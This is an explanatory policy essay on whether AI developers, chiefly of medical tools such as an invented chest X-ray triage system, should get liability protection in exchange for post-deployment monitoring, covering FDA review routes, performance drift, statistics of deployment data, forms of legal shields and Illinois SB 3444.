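# Safe harbors that trade legal protection for ongoing monitoring of deployed AI

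## What a monitoring safe harbor is and what it would replace

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from a stated legal consequence if the party meets stated conditions. A monitoring safe harbor protects the developer or user of an AI system from some legal consequences of harm if, after deployment, they monitor the system, report failures and test it at each place where it runs.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a tool that reads chest X-rays and moves any that seem to show a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. One night the tool misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray waits for hours among the routine ones, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The patient sues the company that built the tool. In its defense, the company produces records showing that it had been counting the tool's misses at this hospital and had reported the ones it knew of, and that the hospital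 had tested the tool on its own X-rays before switching it on and several times since. If the court finds that the records meet the safe harbor's conditions, the patient's claim against the company shrinks or fails. In return, regulators and other hospitals get figures on how well the tool works on real patients, which might not otherwise exist.

How much the patient gives up depends on what the claim was worth in the first place.

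### Whom an injured patient can sue

The patient can bring three main kinds of claim under American law. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) explains that a patient claiming negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the injury. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and the standard for a doctor is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. A product liability claim is against the maker and depends on whether the product was defective.

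In the X-ray case, the radiologist, the hospital and the developer could all be sued, and each could blame someone else. The radiologist never knew that an urgent X-ray was waiting. The hospital bought a tool that the vendor described as reliable. The developer may have a license agreement that leaves the final decision to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that a developer escaped liability on that ground in an Alabama wrongful death suit over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities.

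Claims against developers are hard to win for other reasons too. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it is not tangible. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable, which is hard for someone who cannot see inside the model. There is also little case law. The Stanford HAI researchers reviewed 803 court cases and based their analysis on 51 decisions about physical injury from AI or other software, in health care or elsewhere.

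For now, hospitals and clinicians seem to carry most of the risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, a nongovernmental group that publishes guidance on medical AI, told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Several groups want to change that. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's biggest physicians' group, called for laws that would protect physicians who used an AI product as intended and require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an earlier AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities. The brief also criticizes the indemnification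 clauses in vendors' contracts, which settle in advance who pays if there is a claim, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In Congress, a House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

A developer that rarely loses in court has little reason to accept monitoring in exchange for legal protection. That protection becomes worth having if the law begins to hold developers liable more often. A safe harbor for developers could also conflict with the shield the AMA wants for doctors. If a legislature protected both the developer who monitored and the doctor who used the tool as intended, the X-ray patient would have a claim only against the hospital.

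### What the FDA examines before sale

Unlike a lawsuit, which comes after the harm, premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before the company may sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the regulator for medical devices in the United States, including software that counts as a device. AI devices reach the market by one of three routes.

The most common form of FDA premarket review for medical devices is 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA asks for labeling, specifications and performance data, which may come from bench, animal or clinical tests. Makers do not usually have to submit clinical data on safety and effectiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016).

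De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Under the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker submits bench tests, clinical data where relevant, and a comparison of the probable benefits and risks. It must also explain why the FDA's ordinary controls, plus any special ones for that type of device, would keep it reasonably safe. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions.

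Premarket approval is the most demanding route. It covers Class III devices, which sustain life, are very important for preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls for valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The application includes laboratory studies and clinical investigations, with data on each participant.

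Very few AI devices go through premarket approval. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed all 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's public list of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Most AI devices are therefore "cleared" rather than "approved", though writers often confuse the two terms. The systematic review *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 950 devices, of which 924 had 510(k) clearance and four had premarket approval. It found that only 5% of the radiology devices with documents on file had been tested prospectively.

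Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law bars many state-law injury suits over devices that have gone through premarket approval. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). It had largely refused the same protection to 510(k) devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because clearance establishes that a device is similar to an older one, not that it is safe. The maker of the X-ray tool would most likely have used the 510(k) route, so it has no general federal protection from these suits today, and a safe harbor would give it new protection.

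If device B is equivalent to A, and C is equivalent to B, C may still differ a good deal from A. Price (2026) discusses this problem as "predicate creep" in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, and cites a case in which an AI system for finding abnormal breast tissue on MRI scans served as the predicate for one that finds abnormal brain tissue on CT scans. A single fuller review can thus support many lighter ones. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants opened product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices.

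A lot of health software does not get even this much review. The FDA oversees only software that fits the legal definition of a medical device, and it uses enforcement discretion for some products that do, which means it chooses not to enforce a rule that still applies. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) cites weight logs and medication reminders as typical examples. The FDA does not expect their makers to submit an application or register the device.

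Outside medicine, most AI faces no premarket review. A company in the United States can release a chatbot, a coding agent or a program that ranks job applicants without any regulator examining it first. For such products, the only thing a safe harbor could replace is the right to sue.

### Why performance changes after sale

Premarket review suits a product that stays much the same wherever and whenever people use it. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that medical AI varies across places and over time, and most of the case for monitoring depends on that claim.

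Performance varies between sites. Developers tend to train on data from well-resourced academic medical centers, and their systems typically do worse on patients unlike those in the training data. Buyers often cannot tell how much their own patients differ from those the system was trained on. In a study of 903 FDA-authorized devices that Price cites, fewer than one in three reported performance by sex, and fewer than one in four by age. A system's usefulness also depends on the setting. An alert that helps staff on one ward may be a nuisance on another, where staff learn to ignore it. The X-ray tool could be equally accurate in two hospitals and still do no good in the one that has no radiologist on duty at night. In reports to the FDA about AI devices, most complaints were technical, but those about human use or workflow were four times as likely to involve harm to patients.

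A system's performance can also drift, or change over time even when nobody modifies the software. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, systems that predicted sepsis in hospital patients became much less accurate because the patient population had changed within months. Slower causes of drift include new scanners, new treatments, and clinicians changing their habits in response to the AI.

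Developers also update the software, which can fix one fault but introduce another, or break a workflow that staff had built around the old version. The FDA concedes in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that its traditional approach "was not designed for" adaptive AI. Price writes that, as of early 2026, the agency had not authorized any device that alters its own parameters automatically. Large language models add to the difficulty because their output depends on the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever documents the system retrieves. A system may therefore behave differently a month after a reviewer tested it, even without an update.

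Price also cites a finding that 43.4% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance. That is a reason to watch new devices closely, but it could equally be a reason for stricter tests before sale, since better tests would probably have caught some of the faults that surface so fast.

Price proposes a mandate, not a safe harbor. Developers and hospitals would have to share safety information, which would strengthen the duties that regulation and tort law (the law of civil injury) already place on them. That reasoning assumes that tort law keeps its force, but a liability shield, the part of a safe harbor that blocks or limits lawsuits, would weaken it. The government also already has the power to order monitoring. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank that favors closer monitoring of AI devices whose consistency is in real doubt, notes that section 522 of the Federal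 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA require a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already on the market.

Even where the state can require monitoring, it may have reasons to offer legal protection in exchange. Its requirements may not cover everyone who holds the data. Section 522, for example, binds manufacturers of medical devices, but much of the data is held by hospitals, which are rarely reimbursed for monitoring and gain little by sharing what they find. Developers may also need protection from the legal risk that monitoring creates. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes that information about how an AI system behaves helps injured people see what caused their injury and bring a claim. A developer that keeps careful records of its failures is therefore creating evidence for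 plaintiffs, and without some protection it may prefer not to monitor. This seems the best reason to offer a safe harbor, though it supports protecting the records and perhaps not all of the developer's conduct.

### Three trades that share a name

People in this field use "safe harbor" for at least three different exchanges, and can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

One form of legal protection is a waiver of premarket review, which lets a company sell or change its product with less examination beforehand in exchange for providing data afterwards. Patients keep their right to sue. The FDA can legally require drug makers to conduct further studies after approval, and the history of those studies shows how reliably companies deliver evidence they owe on a product already on sale. The agency's predetermined change control plans are a limited waiver for updates,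 since they let the maker of an AI device carry out changes the FDA authorized in advance without a new submission. For generative AI, the FDA has so far discussed monitoring alongside premarket review. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 pairs tests before sale with monitoring in proportion to risk. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the agency to keep its current approaches to evaluation and to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

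Protecting outsiders differs from protecting the company because the company gives up a right to sue. A researcher who probes someone else's AI system for faults may break its terms of service or a computer crime law, and a safe harbor removes some of that danger. The evidence comes from cybersecurity, where many organizations publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which are rules for reporting security flaws, usually with a promise not to sue those who follow them. This experience can show how to get more faults reported, but not whether a developer with immunity from patients' lawsuits would take more care or less. Only a small minority of the people who sent comments to NTIA discussed safe harbors, and they made the same distinction. A number of them wanted a safe harbor for researchers, while some doubted that AI companies should have one for harm that their systems cause.

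Offering a shield from lawsuits in return for monitoring, as in the X-ray case, has the least direct evidence behind it. A drug maker gains no immunity from injury suits by finishing its studies, and a device maker gains none by following its change plan. Any version of the bargain depends on companies carrying out their duties after a sale, and the drug record can still show whether they do. Predictions about whether a shield would lead companies to monitor more or to take less care are for now mostly inferences from incentives.

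## Deciding what counts as better safety data

To judge whether a monitoring safe harbor is a good trade, a designer has to know whether it produces better data than premarket review of the same product would have.

The FDA is still working out how to judge such data for AI. *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports that in September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time. That December, the FDA (2025) announced final guidance on when real-world data are good enough to support its decisions about medical devices.

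Six tests cover most of what a designer would want to know.

| Test | What to ask | Which kind of data tends to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Are there enough to measure a failure rate or catch a rare failure? | Deployment |
| Fit | Do the patients, sites and staff resemble those where people will use the tool? | Deployment |
| Denominator | How many uses did the failures come from? | Premarket, though software that logs every use can match it |
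| True answer | Does anyone establish independently who had the condition? | Premarket |
| Comparison group | What would have happened without the tool? | Premarket, if the study has a control group |
| Time | How long do patients face a problem before anyone sees it? | Premarket for faults present from the start, deployment for those that appear later |

Investigators in a premarket study choose the cases, so they know how many there are, and they can pay experts to establish which patients really had the condition. Deployment produces far more cases, drawn from the patients and hospitals the AI actually serves, but often nobody is required to confirm whether each patient had the condition.

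Adding cases does not make up for data that fails the other tests. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that enlarging a study does not reduce bias, meaning error that consistently pushes an estimate too high or too low. A million X-rays labeled with unreliable diagnoses would yield a very precise but wrong figure.

The FDA has long accepted that some evidence can wait until a product is on sale. Its *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) lets makers study rare harms and long-term performance after approval in suitable cases, because a trial big or long enough to measure them would delay a useful device. It also warns that patient safety could suffer if the later data do not arrive in time. The guidance covers only devices on the premarket approval route, where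 the FDA can withdraw its approval if the evidence proves inadequate.

### What premarket review of AI devices has produced

A good premarket study should establish the true answer reliably and use a suitable comparison group. The public record for AI devices suggests that few studies have done both.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices that reached the market between 1995 and July 2023. Six devices had data from a randomized trial, which is 0.9% of the total, or 1.6% of the 368 devices whose summaries named a study design. The summaries reported a safety assessment for 195 devices (28.2%) and an assessment of bias, such as separate results by sex, age or race, for 60 (8.7%). Only 166 (24%) gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it detects, and three reported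 any patient outcomes. Among the summaries that gave these figures, the median study size was 300 people and the median number of sites was four.

Makers reported bias assessments for 2.5% of the devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later, but the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (55.9%). The documents for another 218 stated that there had been no such study, and those for the remaining 180 did not specify whether there had been one. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomized, 41 were prospective but not randomized, 193 were retrospective, and 259 had no stated design.

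Of the 505 devices with a study, 145 (28.7%) had results by sex and 117 (23.2%) had results by age. Price quotes these percentages, but of all 903 devices, only 16% had results by sex and 13% by age.

Both research teams could see only what the FDA publishes, and makers may have submitted more evidence. The studies also draw on the same list, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Still, a hospital choosing a tool has to rely on much the same documents and cannot use evidence that stays in the FDA's files.

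Little had changed by the end of 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was accuracy or some other stand-in for patients' health. Three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some, but the undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

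Deployment data therefore don't have to be very good to improve on the FDA's current premarket review, but they would have to be much better to improve on a well-run trial at many hospitals.

### What recalls can and cannot tell

Recalls offer some evidence of what premarket review lets through. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events, 79 of them within a year of clearance. That share, the 43.4% Price cites, is about double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

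Of all the devices, 96.6% had no recall in their first year, so this figure does not mean that nearly half of AI devices fail that early. The 182 recall events came from 60 devices, some of which were recalled many times. The study also had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Their late recalls, if any, had not happened yet, which makes the early share of recalls look larger than it will eventually be.

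Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This would strengthen the case for stricter testing before sale, but a more recent study makes it less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures still show more recalls among devices without a clinical study, at 7.8%, than among those with one, at 2.6%.

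Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the devices. Devices with missing information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the risk of recall at any given time, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 included no difference. Whether the device included hardware was a much stronger predictor. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so some of the effect they attribute to missing validation may come from hardware.

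A more basic problem with using recalls to measure safety is that somebody has to notice the fault first. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* lists the reasons 40 devices were recalled. Many are faults that a user could see, such as flipped images, a scan from the wrong patient or a system that would not start up. Only one device was recalled for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. A tool that fails to flag a collapsed lung gives no error message, so recall rates can be low even when tools miss many cases.

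### How much a given number of cases can show

Suppose the maker of the invented X-ray tool tests it before sale on 300 X-rays from patients with a collapsed lung, and the tool flags 285 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 95%.

Another 300 patients would probably have given a slightly different result. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated studies. A common approximation for the margin on either side is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300), or about 0.025. The tool's measured sensitivity was 95%, so the interval runs from about 92.5% to 97.5%.

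Smaller studies give much less precise estimates. In a worked example in the 2007 guidance, a test detects 44 of 51 true cases (86.3%), with a 95% confidence interval of 74.3% to 93.2%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

A different calculation applies when a study finds no failures of some kind. Suppose the tool never attached its result to the wrong patient in those 300 X-rays. The true rate of such mix-ups could still be above zero. If each X-ray has a probability *p* of a mix-up, the chance of seeing none in *n* X-rays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that rate is very close to 3/*n*.

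This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and described it as a good guide for more than 30 patients. For the X-ray tool, no mix-ups in 300 X-rays means an upper limit of 1%. A hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year could have as many as 100 mix-ups a year, even though the premarket test found none. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 300 patients were over 75, the upper limit for them would be 5%.

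Deployment data have their clearest advantage in measuring rare harms. In the 1990s, makers of a new type of contact lens wanted permission for 30 days of continuous wear. The main worry was a severe corneal infection too rare for an ordinary premarket study to measure. According to the 2015 guidance, the FDA had the makers study milder, more common corneal problems before approval and follow users for about 5,000 patient-years after it. By the rule of three, no infections in 5,000 patient-years would have put the rate below about 6 in 10,000 a year.

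How strongly a clean record suggests safety depends on how thoroughly people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. For example, a million X-rays without a known mix-up would put the rate below 3 in a million if staff would have noticed every mix-up, but would be no evidence of a low rate if staff had no way of noticing them.

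### Ten hospitals where the tool does worse

Suppose that 100 hospitals buy the invented tool. Each hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, and 1% of them, or 100, show a collapsed lung. At 90 hospitals the tool performs as it did in the premarket test. At the other 10 its true sensitivity is 85%, perhaps because they have older scanners.

| Invented example: one hospital, one year | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 85% |
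|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Expected misses | 5 | 15 |
| Expected reports, if staff report one miss in ten | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The premarket test could easily have missed this. Among cleared AI devices that report the number of test sites, the median is four. If the maker had picked four of these 100 hospitals at random, there would have been a 65% chance of including none of the ten. The real chance may have been higher, because developers prefer academic centers.

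Pooling the data from all 100 hospitals would not reveal the problem either. Together they have 10,000 true cases a year and 600 expected misses, which makes the overall sensitivity 94%. That is well within the range from the premarket test, so the maker could truthfully report that the tool was performing as expected. The 2007 guidance recommends reporting results by clinical site, and a safe harbor would need the same rule to catch problems like this one.

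Suppose instead that every hospital finds out the true answer for every X-ray and publishes its count of misses. The counts will vary by chance, so a regulator needs a threshold for investigating. If it investigates any hospital with 11 or more misses in the year, it can expect to catch about nine of the ten bad hospitals, and it would also investigate about one of the 90 good ones. No premarket study of realistic size could match that result.

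The regulator would do much worse if it had only voluntary reports and staff reported one miss in ten. The ten bad hospitals would send in about 15 reports between them and the 90 good ones about 45, so three quarters of the reports would come from hospitals where the tool works as intended. More than a fifth of the bad hospitals would report nothing. To limit mistaken investigations to about one good hospital, as before, the regulator would have to set the threshold at three reports, and it would then catch only about two of the ten bad hospitals.

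Even this assumes that all hospitals report at the same rate. A good hospital with conscientious staff who report three misses in ten would also send 1.5 reports a year, so it would look like a bad one. A regulator cannot turn reports into a failure rate without knowing what share of failures people report, even if it has a perfect count of the X-rays. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using spontaneous reports to work out how common a side effect is.

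### Checking the X-rays that the tool did not flag

Checking every X-ray sounds laborious, so a hospital might prefer to check only those the tool flagged. It would learn how many flags were right, which would help it judge false alarms, but it could not calculate sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool finds. Calculating it requires a count of the missed cases, which are all among the X-rays that the tool did not flag. At one of the ten bad hospitals, staff who checked only the flagged X-rays would confirm about 85 collapsed lungs in a year. They could not tell from that count whether the tool had found 85 out of 100 cases, or whether there were only 89 cases that year and nothing was wrong. A hospital that ignored the unflagged X-rays would count no misses and calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

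Statisticians call this verification bias. The remedy in the 2007 guidance is to establish the true answer for a random sample of the remaining cases and adjust the calculation accordingly. If each hospital in the invented example checked a random tenth of its unflagged X-rays, a bad site would find about 1.5 misses on average and a good one about 0.5.

These numbers are the same as for voluntary reports, but they are more useful. The hospital knows that it checked a tenth, so it can multiply by ten, whereas nobody knows what fraction of misses staff report. Across all 100 hospitals, the samples would turn up about 60 misses, enough for a fair estimate of the tool's overall sensitivity. The estimate for any single hospital would still be very rough after one year. A regulator can therefore use sampling to judge how the tool performs overall, but would need something close to full checking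 to find the ten bad hospitals.

The X-ray tool is an easy case. It only changes the order of the queue, and a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so a hospital could compare all the radiologists' reports with the tool's flags at modest cost. The main weakness is that radiologists also miss things. If they overlooked five of the 15 collapsed lungs that the tool had missed, the hospital would count 95 true cases and ten misses, and would calculate a sensitivity of 89% instead of the true 85%.

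Radiologists who can see the flags may also examine the flagged X-rays more closely. The 2007 guidance advises against any benchmark that depends on the result of the test being evaluated, because such a benchmark tends to favor that test. Having a second radiologist reread a sample of the X-rays without seeing the flags would avoid this bias, at some expense.

Other tools have no equivalent of the radiologist who reads everything. A system that predicts sepsis, for example, may monitor patients whom nobody else is assessing for it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, which found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A hospital could get the 18% figure from its alert log, but to get the 67% figure, someone had to identify the patients with sepsis who had triggered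 no alert.

### Whether the tool made the difference

Even perfectly accurate sensitivity figures do not show whether the tool leaves patients better or worse off. Without it, the hospital would presumably have read its X-rays in order of arrival, and a patient whose collapsed lung the tool missed might have waited just as long. A miss adds to the patient's wait only to the extent that the tool has moved other X-rays ahead in the queue.

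The same problem arises when outcomes improve. If fewer patients suffer lasting harm from collapsed lungs in the year after a hospital installs the tool, the tool may be the reason, but the hospital may also have hired a night radiologist or seen patients with milder cases. Figures from that hospital alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers who study drugs after approval regularly face this problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that might damage the liver. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them developed a liver problem, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 liver problems in these patients even without the drug, so they could have learned little about the drug from a count above zero. They added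 a comparison group of similar size from the same period and a larger one from a different period.

Users of AI tools could do something similar. A hospital group could install the X-ray tool at its sites in random order over a year, then compare waiting times and outcomes at sites that have the tool with those at sites that do not yet have it. Ordinary monitoring will not produce that comparison, because once every hospital has the tool, there are none without it to compare against. A designer who wants to know what effect the tool has must ask for a comparison group before the rollout begins.

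Some decisions don't require evidence of how a tool has affected patients. If the tool's sensitivity at one hospital is 85% when the maker promised 95%, the regulator has reason to act whatever the effect on patients has been so far. But a claim that the tool saves lives does require such evidence, as does a patient's claim in court that a missed flag caused an injury.

### How long the answer takes

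Patients who supply deployment data are exposed to the tool's errors while the data are collected. In the invented example, a year of full checking would identify most of the ten bad hospitals, but during that year those ten would together have about 100 more misses than if the tool had worked as promised. If only one miss in ten were reported, it would take ten years to receive as many reports from each hospital as the number of misses full checking would find there in one year, and by then there would have been about 1,000 extra misses.

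After a fault is found, resolving the recall can also take years. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

A premarket test that happened to include one of the ten hospitals might have protected all of these patients. It could not have helped patients at a hospital where the tool worked well at first but got worse two years later, after a change of scanner. Only continued monitoring would find that decline, and how soon would depend on how many true cases the hospital sees. A hospital with ten collapsed lungs a year would need a decade to gather the 100 cases that the hospitals in this example see in one year. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires each site to test the tool on its own patients.

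## Choosing the legal protection to offer

In the invented example, it takes a year of full checking to find the ten hospitals where the X-ray tool does worse. A legislature that wants developers to arrange such checking has to decide how much to limit injured patients' claims in return.

The table ranks six of the ways American law can protect a defendant, roughly from strongest to weakest. Here, the defendant is the developer of the X-ray tool.

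| Form of protection | Who must prove what | What the patient can recover from the developer | When the court examines the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The developer usually has to show that it qualifies | Nothing for the harms the statute covers | Early, often before the two sides exchange evidence |
| Federal preemption | The developer must show that federal law displaces the claim | Damages only for breaking a state duty that matches a federal one | Early, usually as a question of law for the judge |
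| Affirmative defense | The developer must prove that it met the conditions | Nothing if the defense succeeds, full damages if it fails | After the exchange of evidence, often at trial |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | The patient must bring evidence that the developer was careless | Full damages if the patient overcomes the presumption | When the judge or jury decides whether the developer took care |
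| Cap on damages | The patient proves the claim as usual, and the developer shows that it qualifies for the cap | Damages up to the cap | After a finding of liability |
| Bar on using reports as evidence | The patient proves the claim without the reports | Full damages if other evidence is enough | When the patient asks for the reports or tries to use them |

A statute can change any of these rules, and the ranking depends on the details. Immunity with many exceptions may protect a developer less than a low cap on damages.

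Immunity and preemption are valuable to developers because they let a judge dismiss a case before it becomes expensive. Early dismissal also means that the patient's lawyers never see the company's internal records. Lawsuits are one way the public learns about faulty products, so these protections give up one source of safety data in the hope that monitoring will provide a better one. An affirmative defense keeps lawsuits available as a source for longer. The developer has to bring its monitoring records to court and persuade a judge or jury that they are complete, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

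In a negligence suit, the patient already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption of due care adds little protection unless the statute also requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it. With a cap on damages, the court still decides fault in the usual way, but the most severely injured patients lose the most compensation because their losses are most likely to exceed the cap.

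Barring the reports from evidence usually weakens the patient's case the least, because the patient can still rely on the X-ray, the hospital's records and expert witnesses. It also directly addresses the worry that a developer's records of its failures will be used against it. NTIA raised a similar idea in 2024, when it asked whether organizations that disclose harmful incidents should get a safe harbor. It added that a safe harbor might also help companies share safety information with each other.

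### Premarket approval already earns a shield

The strongest protection a device maker can get today comes from premarket approval and depends little on monitoring. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) arose from a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its limit of eight, in a type of artery that the label warned against. The patient and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic.

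They lost because federal law forbids states to set safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA had set requirements specific to this catheter when it approved it. A verdict that Medtronic should have designed or labeled it differently would have imposed a further state requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that premarket approval can block, including strict liability (liability without fault) and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labeling and sale.

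The court had reached the opposite result in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker. The failure was probably caused by a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The lead had only 510(k) clearance, and the FDA had warned Medtronic by letter not to imply that it had official approval. According to figures from the 1980s that the court cited, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission and 1,200 on an application for premarket approval.

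Most makers of AI devices are in roughly the same legal position as Medtronic in *Lohr*. A maker that wanted the *Riegel* shield would have to obtain premarket approval, using evidence gathered before sale. After sale, it would have to report deaths and serious injuries, among other duties, and the FDA could withdraw the approval. But the shield covers the device as the FDA approved it, however it performs later. Suppose the X-ray tool had premarket approval and its sensitivity at one hospital fell from 95% to 85% after a change of scanner. The software would still match the approved version, so a patient probably could not argue that the company should have designed it to cope with the new scanner.

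Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had warned that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a product's potential problems. The majority worried instead that a jury may demand changes that leave patients as a whole worse off, because it sees the person whom a design injured but not the patients who benefited from it. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision to the FDA, provided the FDA has good evidence about how the device performs now.

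Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which rest on a state duty that matches a federal requirement. Sreekumar and Horton, in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, give the example of a maker that fails to report incidents. They also explain that some courts have found preemption for devices that went through a less strict review than premarket approval, if the FDA had set special controls for that device type.

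Special controls can include postmarket surveillance, so the FDA might be able to create a weak monitoring safe harbor without a new statute. If it made specific monitoring duties a special control for tools that sort X-rays, a maker that complied could argue that no state may demand more monitoring. A patient could still sue a maker that did not comply, if state law recognized a matching duty. The argument would protect makers only on matters the FDA had addressed, and only if courts accepted it, so makers could not count on it.

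### Illinois SB 3444 and immunity for published plans

In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly considered a much broader shield for the developers of the largest AI models. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would have applied only to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

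Developers would have been immune unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so victims of ordinary negligence would have recovered nothing from them. In return, a developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it "prior to the release of the frontier model". At release, it would also have had to publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks. The bill did not state who would have to prove that the developer had met these conditions.

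Publishing these two documents does not amount to monitoring. The protocol had to describe how the developer would watch for critical harm and respond to it, but only for models that the developer deployed itself. The developer had to follow the protocol only until release, when monitoring would begin, so it could have published a monitoring plan, dropped it the day after release and kept its immunity. It could also have redacted trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents. It did not need to publish either document if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

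Developers with a similar protocol of their own could qualify in two other ways, which come somewhat closer to monitoring. They could agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Or they could sign an agreement that gave a federal agency access to their models for research and evaluation and allowed the government to release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. Such an agreement could have produced useful data after a model's release, but only if the agency chose to study the model.

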